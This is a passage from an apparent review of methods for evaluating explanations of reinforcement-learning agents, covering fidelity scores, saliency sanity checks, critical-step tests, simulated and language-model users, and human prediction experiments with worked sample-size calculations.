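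The benchmark can expose bad explanations. In the game Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods ranked the features badly. Hiding the features they rated important changed the agent's action less often than hiding those they rated unimportant. The exception was TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It fits a large collection of decision trees to the agent's behaviour and calculates how much each feature contributes to their output. Across the four games with numerical states, it had the best result in seven of eight comparisons on AIM and AUM.

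The noise-based scores, PGI and PGU, rank the methods differently. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP ranked first of seven methods on AIM and AUM but sixth on PGI and fifth on PGU. Another method, TabularLIME, won four of the eight comparisons on PGI and PGU but none on AIM and AUM. All four scores are supposed to measure fidelity, so a researcher could make either method look more faithful by choosing which scores to report.

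Xiong and colleagues blame the noise, which they say lacks a solid theoretical basis. They may be right, but setting a feature to zero is not obviously better. For a robot's distance sensor, a reading of zero would mean that the robot is touching an obstacle. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the features in two ways, by signed value and by absolute value, and kept whichever result was better. Two of the methods produce only positive values, so their two rankings were identical and they could not benefit from this choice.

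### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency method can produce a convincing map without using anything the agent has learned. If it mostly traces outlines, for example, a person in the image will stand out even if the network ignores people. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for this. The researcher computes a map for the trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method cannot show what the agent learned in training.

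Qing and colleagues list changes to a network's parameters under robustness, where an explanation should stay the same. This requirement fits small adjustments that don't change the robot's behaviour. It is compatible with requiring the explanation to change when every weight is replaced, because replacing them all destroys the policy.

The sanity check can only rule methods out. If a map changes when the network's weights change, it depends on the network in some way, but it may still mark the wrong parts of the image.

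### Randomising actions at critical steps

Some explanations mark moments in an episode instead of parts of an image. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed *EDGE*, a method that learns to predict an agent's final reward from recordings of its games and reports which time steps contributed most to the prediction. To test it, they made the agent act at random at those steps and measured how much the reward changed.

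They could not simply alter the recording, because a different action would have led to different states afterwards. Instead, they restart the game and replay the recorded actions up to the longest unbroken run of critical steps. During this run the agent takes random actions, and then it finishes the game normally. The fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest change possible in the game. A lower score is better, because it means that a short run had a large effect.

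Suppose the robot's trip takes 40 steps, the random actions cause a collision that loses the robot 50 points, and the largest possible change is 60 points. If the explanation marked a run of two steps, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.83), or about −2.8 with natural logarithms. If it marked eight steps, the score is about −1.4. The shorter run has the better, lower score because it locates the danger more precisely.

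The test uses only the longest run of consecutive marked steps, so if an explanation marks steps 7, 31 and 32, the test doesn't check whether step 7 mattered. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs in future work. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that EDGE offers no statistical guarantee that its importance estimates are accurate.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds the randomisation into the explanation method itself. A second network observes the game and, at each step, either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. This network is trained to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the total reward the same. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, these were the moments when the ball approached the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the reward with randomised steps differed from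 the original by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

StateMask also had better fidelity scores than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates. This result is less impressive because the fidelity test resembles StateMask's training. The second network learns where random actions do no harm, and the test checks whether random actions do harm everywhere else. The published figures are also easy to misread, because Cheng and colleagues say they use the EDGE score, but higher scores are better in their paper and lower scores are better in Guo and colleagues' paper.

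Both teams also tested how useful the information is. Cheng and colleagues forced agents to act at random in the 10% of steps that each method rated most critical. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points using StateMask's ratings and by 63 using EDGE's. They then retrained the agents from the critical steps onwards, which raised the win rate in Pong by only 1.9 points. The gain may be small because the agent already played well, but it is also consistent with a limit of these methods, which identify when a random action would be disastrous but not which action would be better.

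### Changing the game to test a claim

Deletion tests and random actions check the explanation, but they don't check the conclusions people usually draw from it. A bright spot over the worker can be accurate and still lead people to the wrong conclusion, as with the orange vests.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning for such conclusions. They found that 11 of the papers used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In 40 of these, researchers suggested what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

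Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. They trained agents to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar in Toybox, a version that lets researchers move objects and make other changes to the game's state. Toybox draws each image from the changed state, whereas hiding pixels can produce an image that could never occur in the game. For each changed situation, the researchers computed three types of saliency map.

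In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map showed a bright spot at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the spot should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too. The spot grew weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right, so its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

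In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often marked the score display. The agent might have been using the score to keep track of where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered the agent's reward, often because it died earlier, but hardly altered how brightly the maps marked the score. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The agent did use the display in some way, but nobody could have predicted from the maps which changes would hurt its performance.

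The remaining claim was that the agent pays attention to enemies that come close. In 1,000 frames of Amidar, two of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically detectable relation between distance and saliency. Saliency rose as one of these enemies came closer and fell as the other did. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, they detected no relation for any of the five.

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments show that a claim can look obvious and still fail a simple test that requires no participants. The experiments cover two games and one type of agent, so they don't show that every claim based on a saliency map is false. To find out whether the delivery robot avoids people or vests, an engineer could hang a vest on an empty trolley in aisle A and see which way the robot turns.

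### The case for leaving people out

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing systems, argue that people should not judge an explanation's fidelity, because they cannot see how the system works and may prefer a plausible explanation that is false. Given a choice between "Turned right because a person was in aisle A" and "Turned right because something orange was in aisle A", most participants would probably choose the first. If the robot actually reacts to orange vests, even a large and careful user study of this kind would support the wrong explanation, and adding participants would only increase statistical confidence in that result.

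Xiong and colleagues similarly worry that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasive explanations over transparent ones, and they add that results vary with the testers' skill. Qing and colleagues consider the absence of human bias the main advantage of computed measures. These tests are also easy to repeat. XRL-Bench includes more than 200,000 recorded decisions from the game Lunar Lander, and researchers can test a new method on the same agents and states as older methods. A team that repeats a user study has to recruit new participants, who may differ from the original ones.

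The argument is strongest against self-reports and weaker against performance measures. Participants who believe that the robot avoids people will predict its behaviour wrongly when somebody walks past in a grey jacket, and their errors would reveal that the explanation is false. But the researcher has to include such a case, and she will think of it only if she suspects that the robot is responding to the vest. In ordinary test scenes, where every worker wears a vest, the false explanation produces correct predictions. A researcher therefore needs to check an explanation against the agent even if she also plans to test it on people.

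### What a good score leaves open

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. In Dunk City Dynasty, a method could rank all 520 numbers in the state in the right order and do well on AIM, but an engineer would still have to read the list and work out what it means. She might overlook the entry that matters, misread it, or understand it and not know what to do. The scores don't measure these problems, because their calculation involves no reader. An algorithm that imitates a reader can show that the explanation contains the information, but not that a person would find it.

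Xiong and colleagues describe a case in which engineers used an explanation to find a programming error. Computer-controlled fighters in the game Naraka: Bladepoint kept attacking twice before a special move, whereas expert players attack once. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to the special move being marked as unavailable. The engineers found that, after an attack, the game no longer registered that the fighter was standing on the ground. Once they fixed the error, the fighters learned the correct sequence. This is good evidence that the method can help, but there was no control condition. Other engineers might have found the error just as quickly in the game's log, and none of XRL-Bench's five scores measures whether an explanation speeds up that search.

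Adding people to a study does not fill this gap if the study asks them the wrong question. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants videos in which their method, StateMask, and three others had marked the critical steps, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes when the agent played almost optimally and 59% when it played less well. The team concluded that StateMask was better at helping people understand an agent. But the participants never had to show that they understood the agent, and a plausible but false explanation would also match their intuition.

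Engineers also cannot use computed scores to compare different kinds of explanation. They can calculate a tree's agreement with the robot, a saliency map's deletion score and the EDGE score of a list of critical steps, but these numbers have no common scale. Qing and colleagues point out that each existing measure applies only to certain types of explanation. In *BXRL*, a paper on explaining recurring patterns in an agent's behaviour, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing such methods in user studies that measure how well participants do. The supervisor could receive the tree one day and the critical steps another, and each time predict where the robot will turn.

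## Tests with simulated users

A simulated user is an algorithm or language model that takes the place of a human participant. It receives an explanation and uses it for a task such as predicting the agent's actions, working out the agent's reward or choosing a move. The researcher counts how often it succeeds. This measures whether a certain kind of reader could use the explanation, whereas a fidelity score compares the explanation with the agent.

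The result depends on how the simulated reader draws its conclusions. Suppose a policy summary includes a clip of the delivery robot turning right at the junction while a worker stands in aisle A. A test question shows the same junction with the worker in aisle B. A reader that imitates finds the most similar clip and predicts another right turn. A reader that infers rewards concludes from the clip that the robot accepts a delay to avoid a collision. With the worker in aisle B, turning left is faster and safer, so this reader correctly predicts a left turn.

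Researchers call the second approach inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. In the clip, the robot takes 15 seconds longer to lower the chance of a collision by 3.5 percentage points. A reader who knows that the robot loses 0.1 points per second can infer that the penalty for a collision is at least (15 × 0.1) / 0.035, or about 43 points. The true penalty is 50, and further clips could narrow the range.

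### Summaries for two kinds of reader

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries for both kinds of reader. They looked for the set of examples $T$ that solves

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)\quad\text{with } |T| = k$$

Here $M$ is the simulated reader, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy it reconstructs from $k$ examples, $\pi^*$ is the agent's real policy, and $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are. For the imitating reader, the researchers added one example at a time, always choosing the one that left the fewest wrong predictions about other states. For the reward-inferring reader, they chose short sequences of actions that ruled out as many wrong rewards as possible.

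The tests used three tasks: a grid of tiles in five colours, with a different reward for each colour, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment. In the HIV task, the agent reads six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give, if any.

Readers usually predicted much less accurately from a summary built for the other type of reader. In the grid world, the reward-inferring reader predicted 91% of the agent's other actions from its own summary but only 20% from the summary for imitators. The imitating reader's accuracy fell from 63% to 24% when the summary was mismatched. In the HIV task, the reward-inferring reader's accuracy fell from 91% to 44%, but the imitating reader's fell only from 89% to 76%. In Pac-Man, however, the reward-inferring reader did about as well with either summary. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage and colleagues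 report that some tasks have summaries that work for both readers, while others require a summary matched to the reader.

### Which reader people resemble

Lage and colleagues then gave the HIV and grid-world summaries to 147 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated readers on the same nine questions. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid world.

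| Task | Summary built for | Imitating reader | Reward-inferring reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid world | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, people resembled the imitating reader. When asked how they made their predictions, 78% described comparing the new patient with the examples, and only one person described working out what the treatment was for. People also did better with the summary for imitators. The simulation had correctly predicted which summary would work better, but it overestimated the difference, predicting 34 percentage points when the actual gap was 12.

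The nine questions also made the choice of summary look more important than it was in the task as a whole. Across all the remaining HIV states, the imitating reader did 13 points worse with the wrong summary. Lage and colleagues chose the summaries and questions because the simulated readers differed on them. That is a sensible way to learn which simulated reader people resemble, but it makes the 12-point gap a poor estimate of how much a better summary would help in ordinary use.

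In the grid world, neither simulated reader predicted participants' performance well. Participants did equally badly with both summaries. Judging by their descriptions, 27% seemed to infer rewards and 15% seemed to imitate, while the rest were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating, but the first group did no better with the summary built for reward inference than with the other one. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told it responded only to tile colour. The simulated readers could not make this mistake because the researchers had given them the relevant features.

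### Teaching people how a car drives

Two readers who both infer rewards can still differ in how precisely they do it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested several versions of this reader with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as its distance from another car, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The reader starts with many candidate sets of weights, written $\theta$, and updates their probabilities after each example of the car's driving, $\xi_i$:

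$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

A reader with exact inference rejects every candidate under which the observed drive would not have been the best possible one. People can hardly judge this so precisely, so Huang and colleagues also modelled five distinct approximate readers, who tolerate small differences between the observed drive and the drive a candidate would have produced. They measured the difference by reward, by distance between the two paths, or by strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. Some of these readers rejected a candidate once the difference passed a threshold, and others only considered it less likely.

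For each reader, a program chose the most informative examples from 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. A reader would learn little from an empty road, where a cautious driver and an aggressive one would both keep to their lane at the speed limit. The program chose only one example for the exact reader, because it ruled out every wrong candidate.

Huang and colleagues showed the resulting sets of examples to 191 people and discarded the answers of 30 who failed an attention check. In six new situations, participants picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was its confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

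People learned most from the examples chosen for the reader that compares physical paths and rules out candidates. People who saw these examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the one example chosen for the exact reader (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested this reader because it had the best results of five approximate readers, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Most of the other approximate readers led to scores little better than the exact reader's. In a follow-up with 33 more people, the examples that had worked best were not significantly better than examples from random situations (p = 0.23).

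The reason appears to be that people made an assumption the simulated users did not. People who saw the car merge behind another car, but never in front of one, tended to assume that it would always merge behind. They then did worse on merging in front than people who had seen no merging at all. For a simulated user that rules out candidate rewards, another example can never make the true reward less likely. Huang and colleagues added examples until both strategies were covered in each type of situation, and tested this with 63 new participants. The winning method then beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random examples with the same added coverage were not significantly better than random examples without it (p = 0.159).

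Huang and colleagues concluded that inferring rewards is only part of how people generalise, and suggested that people may also copy behaviour directly, as many participants did in Lage and colleagues' HIV task. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that such inference works only if the true reward is among the candidates. A warehouse supervisor who never considers that the robot might respond to orange vests cannot infer that it does, however well someone chooses her clips. Researchers continue to develop this approach. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), for example, uses a model of the user's beliefs to choose demonstrations.

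### Connect Four with hidden colours

A simulated user can also act on an explanation instead of predicting what the agent will do. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. A neural network chooses a move with the whole board visible, and a saliency method rates how much each piece mattered. The same network then chooses again, seeing which squares are occupied but the colours of only the top-rated half of the pieces. If the method picked the right pieces, the network should still play well.

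Wäldchen and colleagues trained their network with up to half of the colours hidden at random, so its training had included missing colours, unlike the covered patches in a deletion test. This weakened its play. With all colours visible, it won 66% of its games against a standard search program, while a network trained on full boards won 94%. The researchers still could not beat the network trained with hidden colours.

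Wäldchen and colleagues held a tournament between saliency methods, with 1,000 games for each pairing. Two common methods, DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation, did best, together with a method that searches directly for the pieces that preserve the network's move. SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity over slightly altered inputs, did worst. They suspect this is because the altered inputs are not valid board positions.

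A second test was less favourable to the search method. It used 500 positions in which the network gave a winning move a probability of at least 90%, and checked whether each method identified the three pieces that the move would join to complete a line. The search method often chose other pieces that led the network to the right move for a different reason. A simulated user can therefore succeed with an explanation that misstates why the agent acted.

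The player in this tournament also differs from a human reader, because it is the network whose move the method explains. It processes the whole board at once and has no memory of earlier turns, whereas a person might remember a piece's colour from a previous turn but overlook a diagonal. The tournament is best understood as an improved fidelity test, since a method can win even if nobody finds its saliency map readable.

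### Language models as participants

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models as simulated users. A language model can read the same instructions and answer the same questions as a participant, so researchers don't have to specify in advance whether it imitates the agent or infers its rewards. This makes it more flexible than the earlier algorithms but harder to predict.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a published experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of the participants. The experiment used a program that classifies cases, not an agent. It compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in a familiar task, judging whether somebody is over the alcohol limit for driving, and in an unfamiliar one, judging whether a chemical is safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations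 were, predicted the program's output for new cases and rated their confidence in their predictions.

The original study tested the effects of familiarity, explanation type and their interaction on each of the three measures, giving nine results. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each matched six. Agreement was best on the predictions and worst on confidence. Qwen's average answers also differed from people's, especially in the unfamiliar task, so a model that agrees with people on which condition does better may not get as many questions right as they do.

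Matching six of nine results is weak support. Coin tosses would match at least six of nine yes-or-no results about a quarter of the time, and testing seven models raised the chance that at least one would do so. The comparison also took the direction of each difference into account, which makes lucky matches rarer, but nine results are still few. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated only one study, and that it may have been in the models' training data.

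*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test concept-based explanations, and cites Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as evidence that such tests tend to agree with human studies. It presents the models' answers as an approximation that can justify a later user study, not as a replacement for real participants. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses language models to simulate people's assessments of counterfactual explanations. These assessments are self-reports, not a measure of performance.

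Two newer studies outside explanation research found clear differences between language models and people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth, which kept it from accurately simulating the study's 30 participants. If a language model also rates explanations too positively, it would favour the plausible but false sentence about why the robot turned right.

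No comparable check is known for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, although one may exist. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) comes close. It asks language models to predict an agent's next action, but it scores their answers against what the agent did. This measures how well they understand the agent, not whether they make the same mistakes as people. The human data for a proper check are available in principle. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation, and a researcher could ask a language model the same questions. Testing saliency maps and video summaries would require models that can interpret images, which Bombassei De Bona and colleagues left for future work.

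Stronger models will not necessarily be better stand-ins for people. In Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' experiment, the smaller of two Llama models agreed with people more often than the larger one. A very capable model might use a 999-node tree to predict every turn the robot makes, even though no supervisor would read the whole tree.

### Checking a simulated user against people

Simulated users let engineers compare different kinds of explanation on one scale. For example, a simulated user can predict the same 100 turns from either a tree or a saliency map. Simulated users can also reveal gaps that a fidelity score does not detect. The clips in a reel of near misses accurately record the robot's behaviour, but a simulated user would struggle to predict the robot's route from them. Because these tests take few resources, a researcher can try hundreds of summaries and show only the most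 promising ones to people.

However, simulated scores can overestimate or underestimate how well people do. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, people did much worse than simulated readers given a matched summary. In the grid world, people got 37% to 38% correct, while simulated readers given a mismatched summary got 11% to 22%. A researcher who discarded summaries with low simulated scores could therefore lose some that people can use.

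Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another, because people mostly imitated in the HIV task but leaned towards inferring rewards in the grid world. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the task affects which approach people take. An engineer who wants to use a simulated supervisor for the delivery robot could first give real supervisors a few explanations with high, middling and low simulated scores, and check whether the explanations rank in the same order by how accurately the supervisors predict the robot's turns. To learn later which explanation helps supervisors find faults, she would have to repeat the comparison with that task.

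## Experiments in which people predict the agent's next action

A person who understands an agent should be able to predict its next action. Researchers test this understanding by showing participants a state $s$ and asking them to pick the agent's action, $\pi(s)$, from a list. They find the correct answer by running the agent in that state, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

### How such an experiment works

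Suppose a researcher wants to know whether counterfactual explanations help warehouse workers predict the delivery robot's next action. In the training phase, all the workers watch the same 20 clips of the robot at junctions, and half the workers also see an explanation after each clip. In the test phase, all the workers see new junctions and predict which of its four actions the robot will take.

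The junctions have to be new because a worker who had already seen one could remember the turn. The workers who see no explanation are the control group, and they need to watch the same clips because people also learn from watching. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a Pac-Man experiment on saliency maps in which participants were right in 56.5% of the first half of the trials and 65.5% of the second half. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake such a practice effect for the effect of the explanation.

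A computer should assign the workers to the two groups at random. If workers could choose, the more curious ones might pick the explanations and also watch the clips more carefully. Some researchers have each person repeat the procedure instead. *RACCER* (2023) compares two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Each participant completes a training phase with ten states and a test phase for one agent, then repeats both phases for a second agent. Practice can help with the second agent, so it is sensible to vary which agent comes first.

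The 25% expected from random guessing can be too low a baseline. If the robot drives forward in 70 of 100 test states, a participant who always answers "forward" gets 70% right without understanding the robot. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test states in which each action is correct equally often.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the workers can still see the explanation during the test. The test measures whether they can use the explanation if it stays visible, and what they learned from it if it is removed.

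### How many people it takes

Suppose the control group guesses and gets $p_1 = 25\%$ right, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to $p_2 = 35\%$. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The number of independent answers she needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

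where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, here 30%. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is 329 answers per group.

If each worker answers one question, the researcher needs 658 workers. Asking each worker several questions is cheaper, but she then needs more answers in total because one person's answers tend to be similar. With $m$ answers per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, she multiplies the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For four answers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so she needs 329 × 1.3 ≈ 428 answers per group, or about 107 people per group.

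Researchers usually have to guess the correlation before the study begins. If it turns out to be 0.3, they need 157 people per group. Each added question reduces the number of people needed by less than the one before. Even with unlimited questions, a correlation of 0.1 would require 33 people per group.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the next action of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and try to destroy their opponent. The agent had four possible actions, and nine variables described its situation.

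The researchers drew a graph by hand to show which variables influence which others, and through which action. For example, building supply depots increases their number, which affects the size of the army and so the number of enemy units it destroys. During the agent's training, a program estimated how strong each influence was. To explain an action, the program follows the graph from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links of the chain. To explain why the agent did not take another action, it compares the chains for the two actions and reports the difference. One explanation for not building barracks was that building supply depots was more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

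Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them evenly into four groups. One group saw these causal explanations, and another saw a more detailed version with additional small actions in the graph. A third group saw an older type of explanation, which only stated that an action was likely to increase a relevant variable. The control group watched the game without explanations.

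Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and, unless they were in the control group, asked why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. In the test they watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four of the test questions required a chain of causes that participants had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required them to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

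| Condition | Average score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant-variable explanation | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The percentages come from a second analysis, in which Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know". Causal explanations led to higher scores than both the control condition (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition. Participants did slightly worse on the questions that required them to combine chains.

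The control group learned little from watching. A participant who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 8. The chance level is uncertain, because Madumal and colleagues describe three choices, "which includes 'I don't know'". If the other two choices were actions, guessing between them would be right half the time, and the control group did barely better than that. If there were three actions, guessing would be right a third of the time.

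The result is good evidence that the causal explanations taught people something useful, but people may have learned about the game rather than the agent. The graph shows how buildings lead to armies and victories, and participants rated their own StarCraft II experience at only 2 out of 5 on average. However, people with more experience did not score significantly better, which suggests that general knowledge of the game was not enough to predict the agent's actions. To test whether learning about the game explains the result, a researcher could give another group the same graph as a description of the rules, without linking it to the agent's decisions.

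Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than the relevant-variable ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, nor did their trust in it on any of the four scales. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to increase trust. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent did play badly, a good explanation should not have made people trust it more.

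### Saliency maps and reward bars together

An explanation can also contain more information than people can use. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, examined this with 124 students who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. The researchers built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants. They split the students into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward decomposition shown as bars, both, or neither.

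The bars showed how much reward the agent predicted from each of six sources, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one. Five types of saliency map showed how much a bar depended on features such as an object's size or remaining health. With four possible targets, there could be 24 bars, each with five maps.

Participants made 14 predictions in a session of up to two hours. For each one, they saw the situation, predicted the target and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

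Prediction accuracy varied widely between situations. In four of them, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little for an explanation to improve. In two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In another, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friendly object, and 77% of participants predicted incorrectly. Predictions did not improve over the session in any group.

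Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations would cancel out real effects, so they looked at each one separately. In three of the 14 situations, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. The researchers think the group with both explanations had too much information. One participant in the control group correctly predicted an attack because the target had the lowest health, while participants with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen.

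The pattern in the predictions is weak evidence on its own. If the groups were equally good and their order in each situation were random, the same two groups would come last and first in at least three situations about one time in ten. The timing data are more convincing. In every situation, the group with both displays took longer than one would expect from adding together the extra time each display took on its own. It also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, describes the mental effort of using both displays as disproportionately high.

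Yet this group did best on another test, in which participants described in their own words, at the end of the session, how the agent made decisions. A researcher scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small additions and deductions for details. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one did not. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and found a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of an effect (p = 0.086).

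The scoring may have favoured the bars. One of the four ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and a display of expected points makes this nearly explicit. Of the 46 people who mentioned it, 36 had seen the bars. But some participants also noticed things that the display did not show directly. Eight realised that the agent expected penalties for harming friendly objects even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

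The researchers randomly assigned explanations to sessions, not to individual students, but the analysis treated all students as independent. This makes all these p-values less certain, because students chose sessions that fitted their timetables, and those in the same session may have resembled each other.

### Naming the danger

The shortest explanations in these studies did well. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained a set of models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Each model learns how strongly its source influences the agent in different states. If a person asks why the agent went up rather than down, a program compares these influences along both paths and produces a one-sentence explanation, for example that the lower path passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that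 "going up feels safer".

In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square in a small grid. Some of the coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous, but participants did not know which. To prevent anyone from gaining an advantage through a lucky first guess, the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after the participant had answered, which made every first prediction wrong. The same shape then stayed dangerous for two more rounds, which counted towards the result.

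After each prediction, all participants saw the correct answer. One group also saw the sentence, a second saw a heatmap of the agent's expected rewards, and a third saw the average action values along both paths, such as 9.85 and 9.69. The group sizes in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Explanation | People | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
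| Sentence | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heatmap | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Action values | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Guessing would get both rounds right 25% of the time, so even the control group learned a good deal from the agent's behaviour. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that the sentence was significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the heatmap or the action values. The significant result is fragile because it compares 18 successes among 21 people with 11 among 20. A chi-squared test on the counts from all four groups gives p = 0.19.

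The groups were small for this purpose. Under the assumptions used earlier, a correlation of 0.1 and an 80% chance of success, the three studies could detect the following improvements on a control group that gets half its answers right:

| Study | People per group | Predictions per person | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 30 | 8 | 16 percentage points |
| Anderson and colleagues | about 31 | 13 after the first explanation | 14 percentage points |
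| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | about 20 | 2 | 31 percentage points |

An explanation that raised accuracy from 50% to 60% would be useful, but all three studies would probably have failed to detect that improvement. Their non-significant results are therefore poor evidence that an explanation doesn't help.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tried their method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with many more sources of reward. They report only automated checks of fidelity there, so it remains untested whether people can still use the explanations when 15 influences compete instead of one danger and one goal.

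### Following a tree by hand

In the prediction test from *ReShap*, 50 participants used one decision tree that imitates an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant traced the tree's decision for four game states. The researchers recorded participants' answers, response times and trust in the tree.

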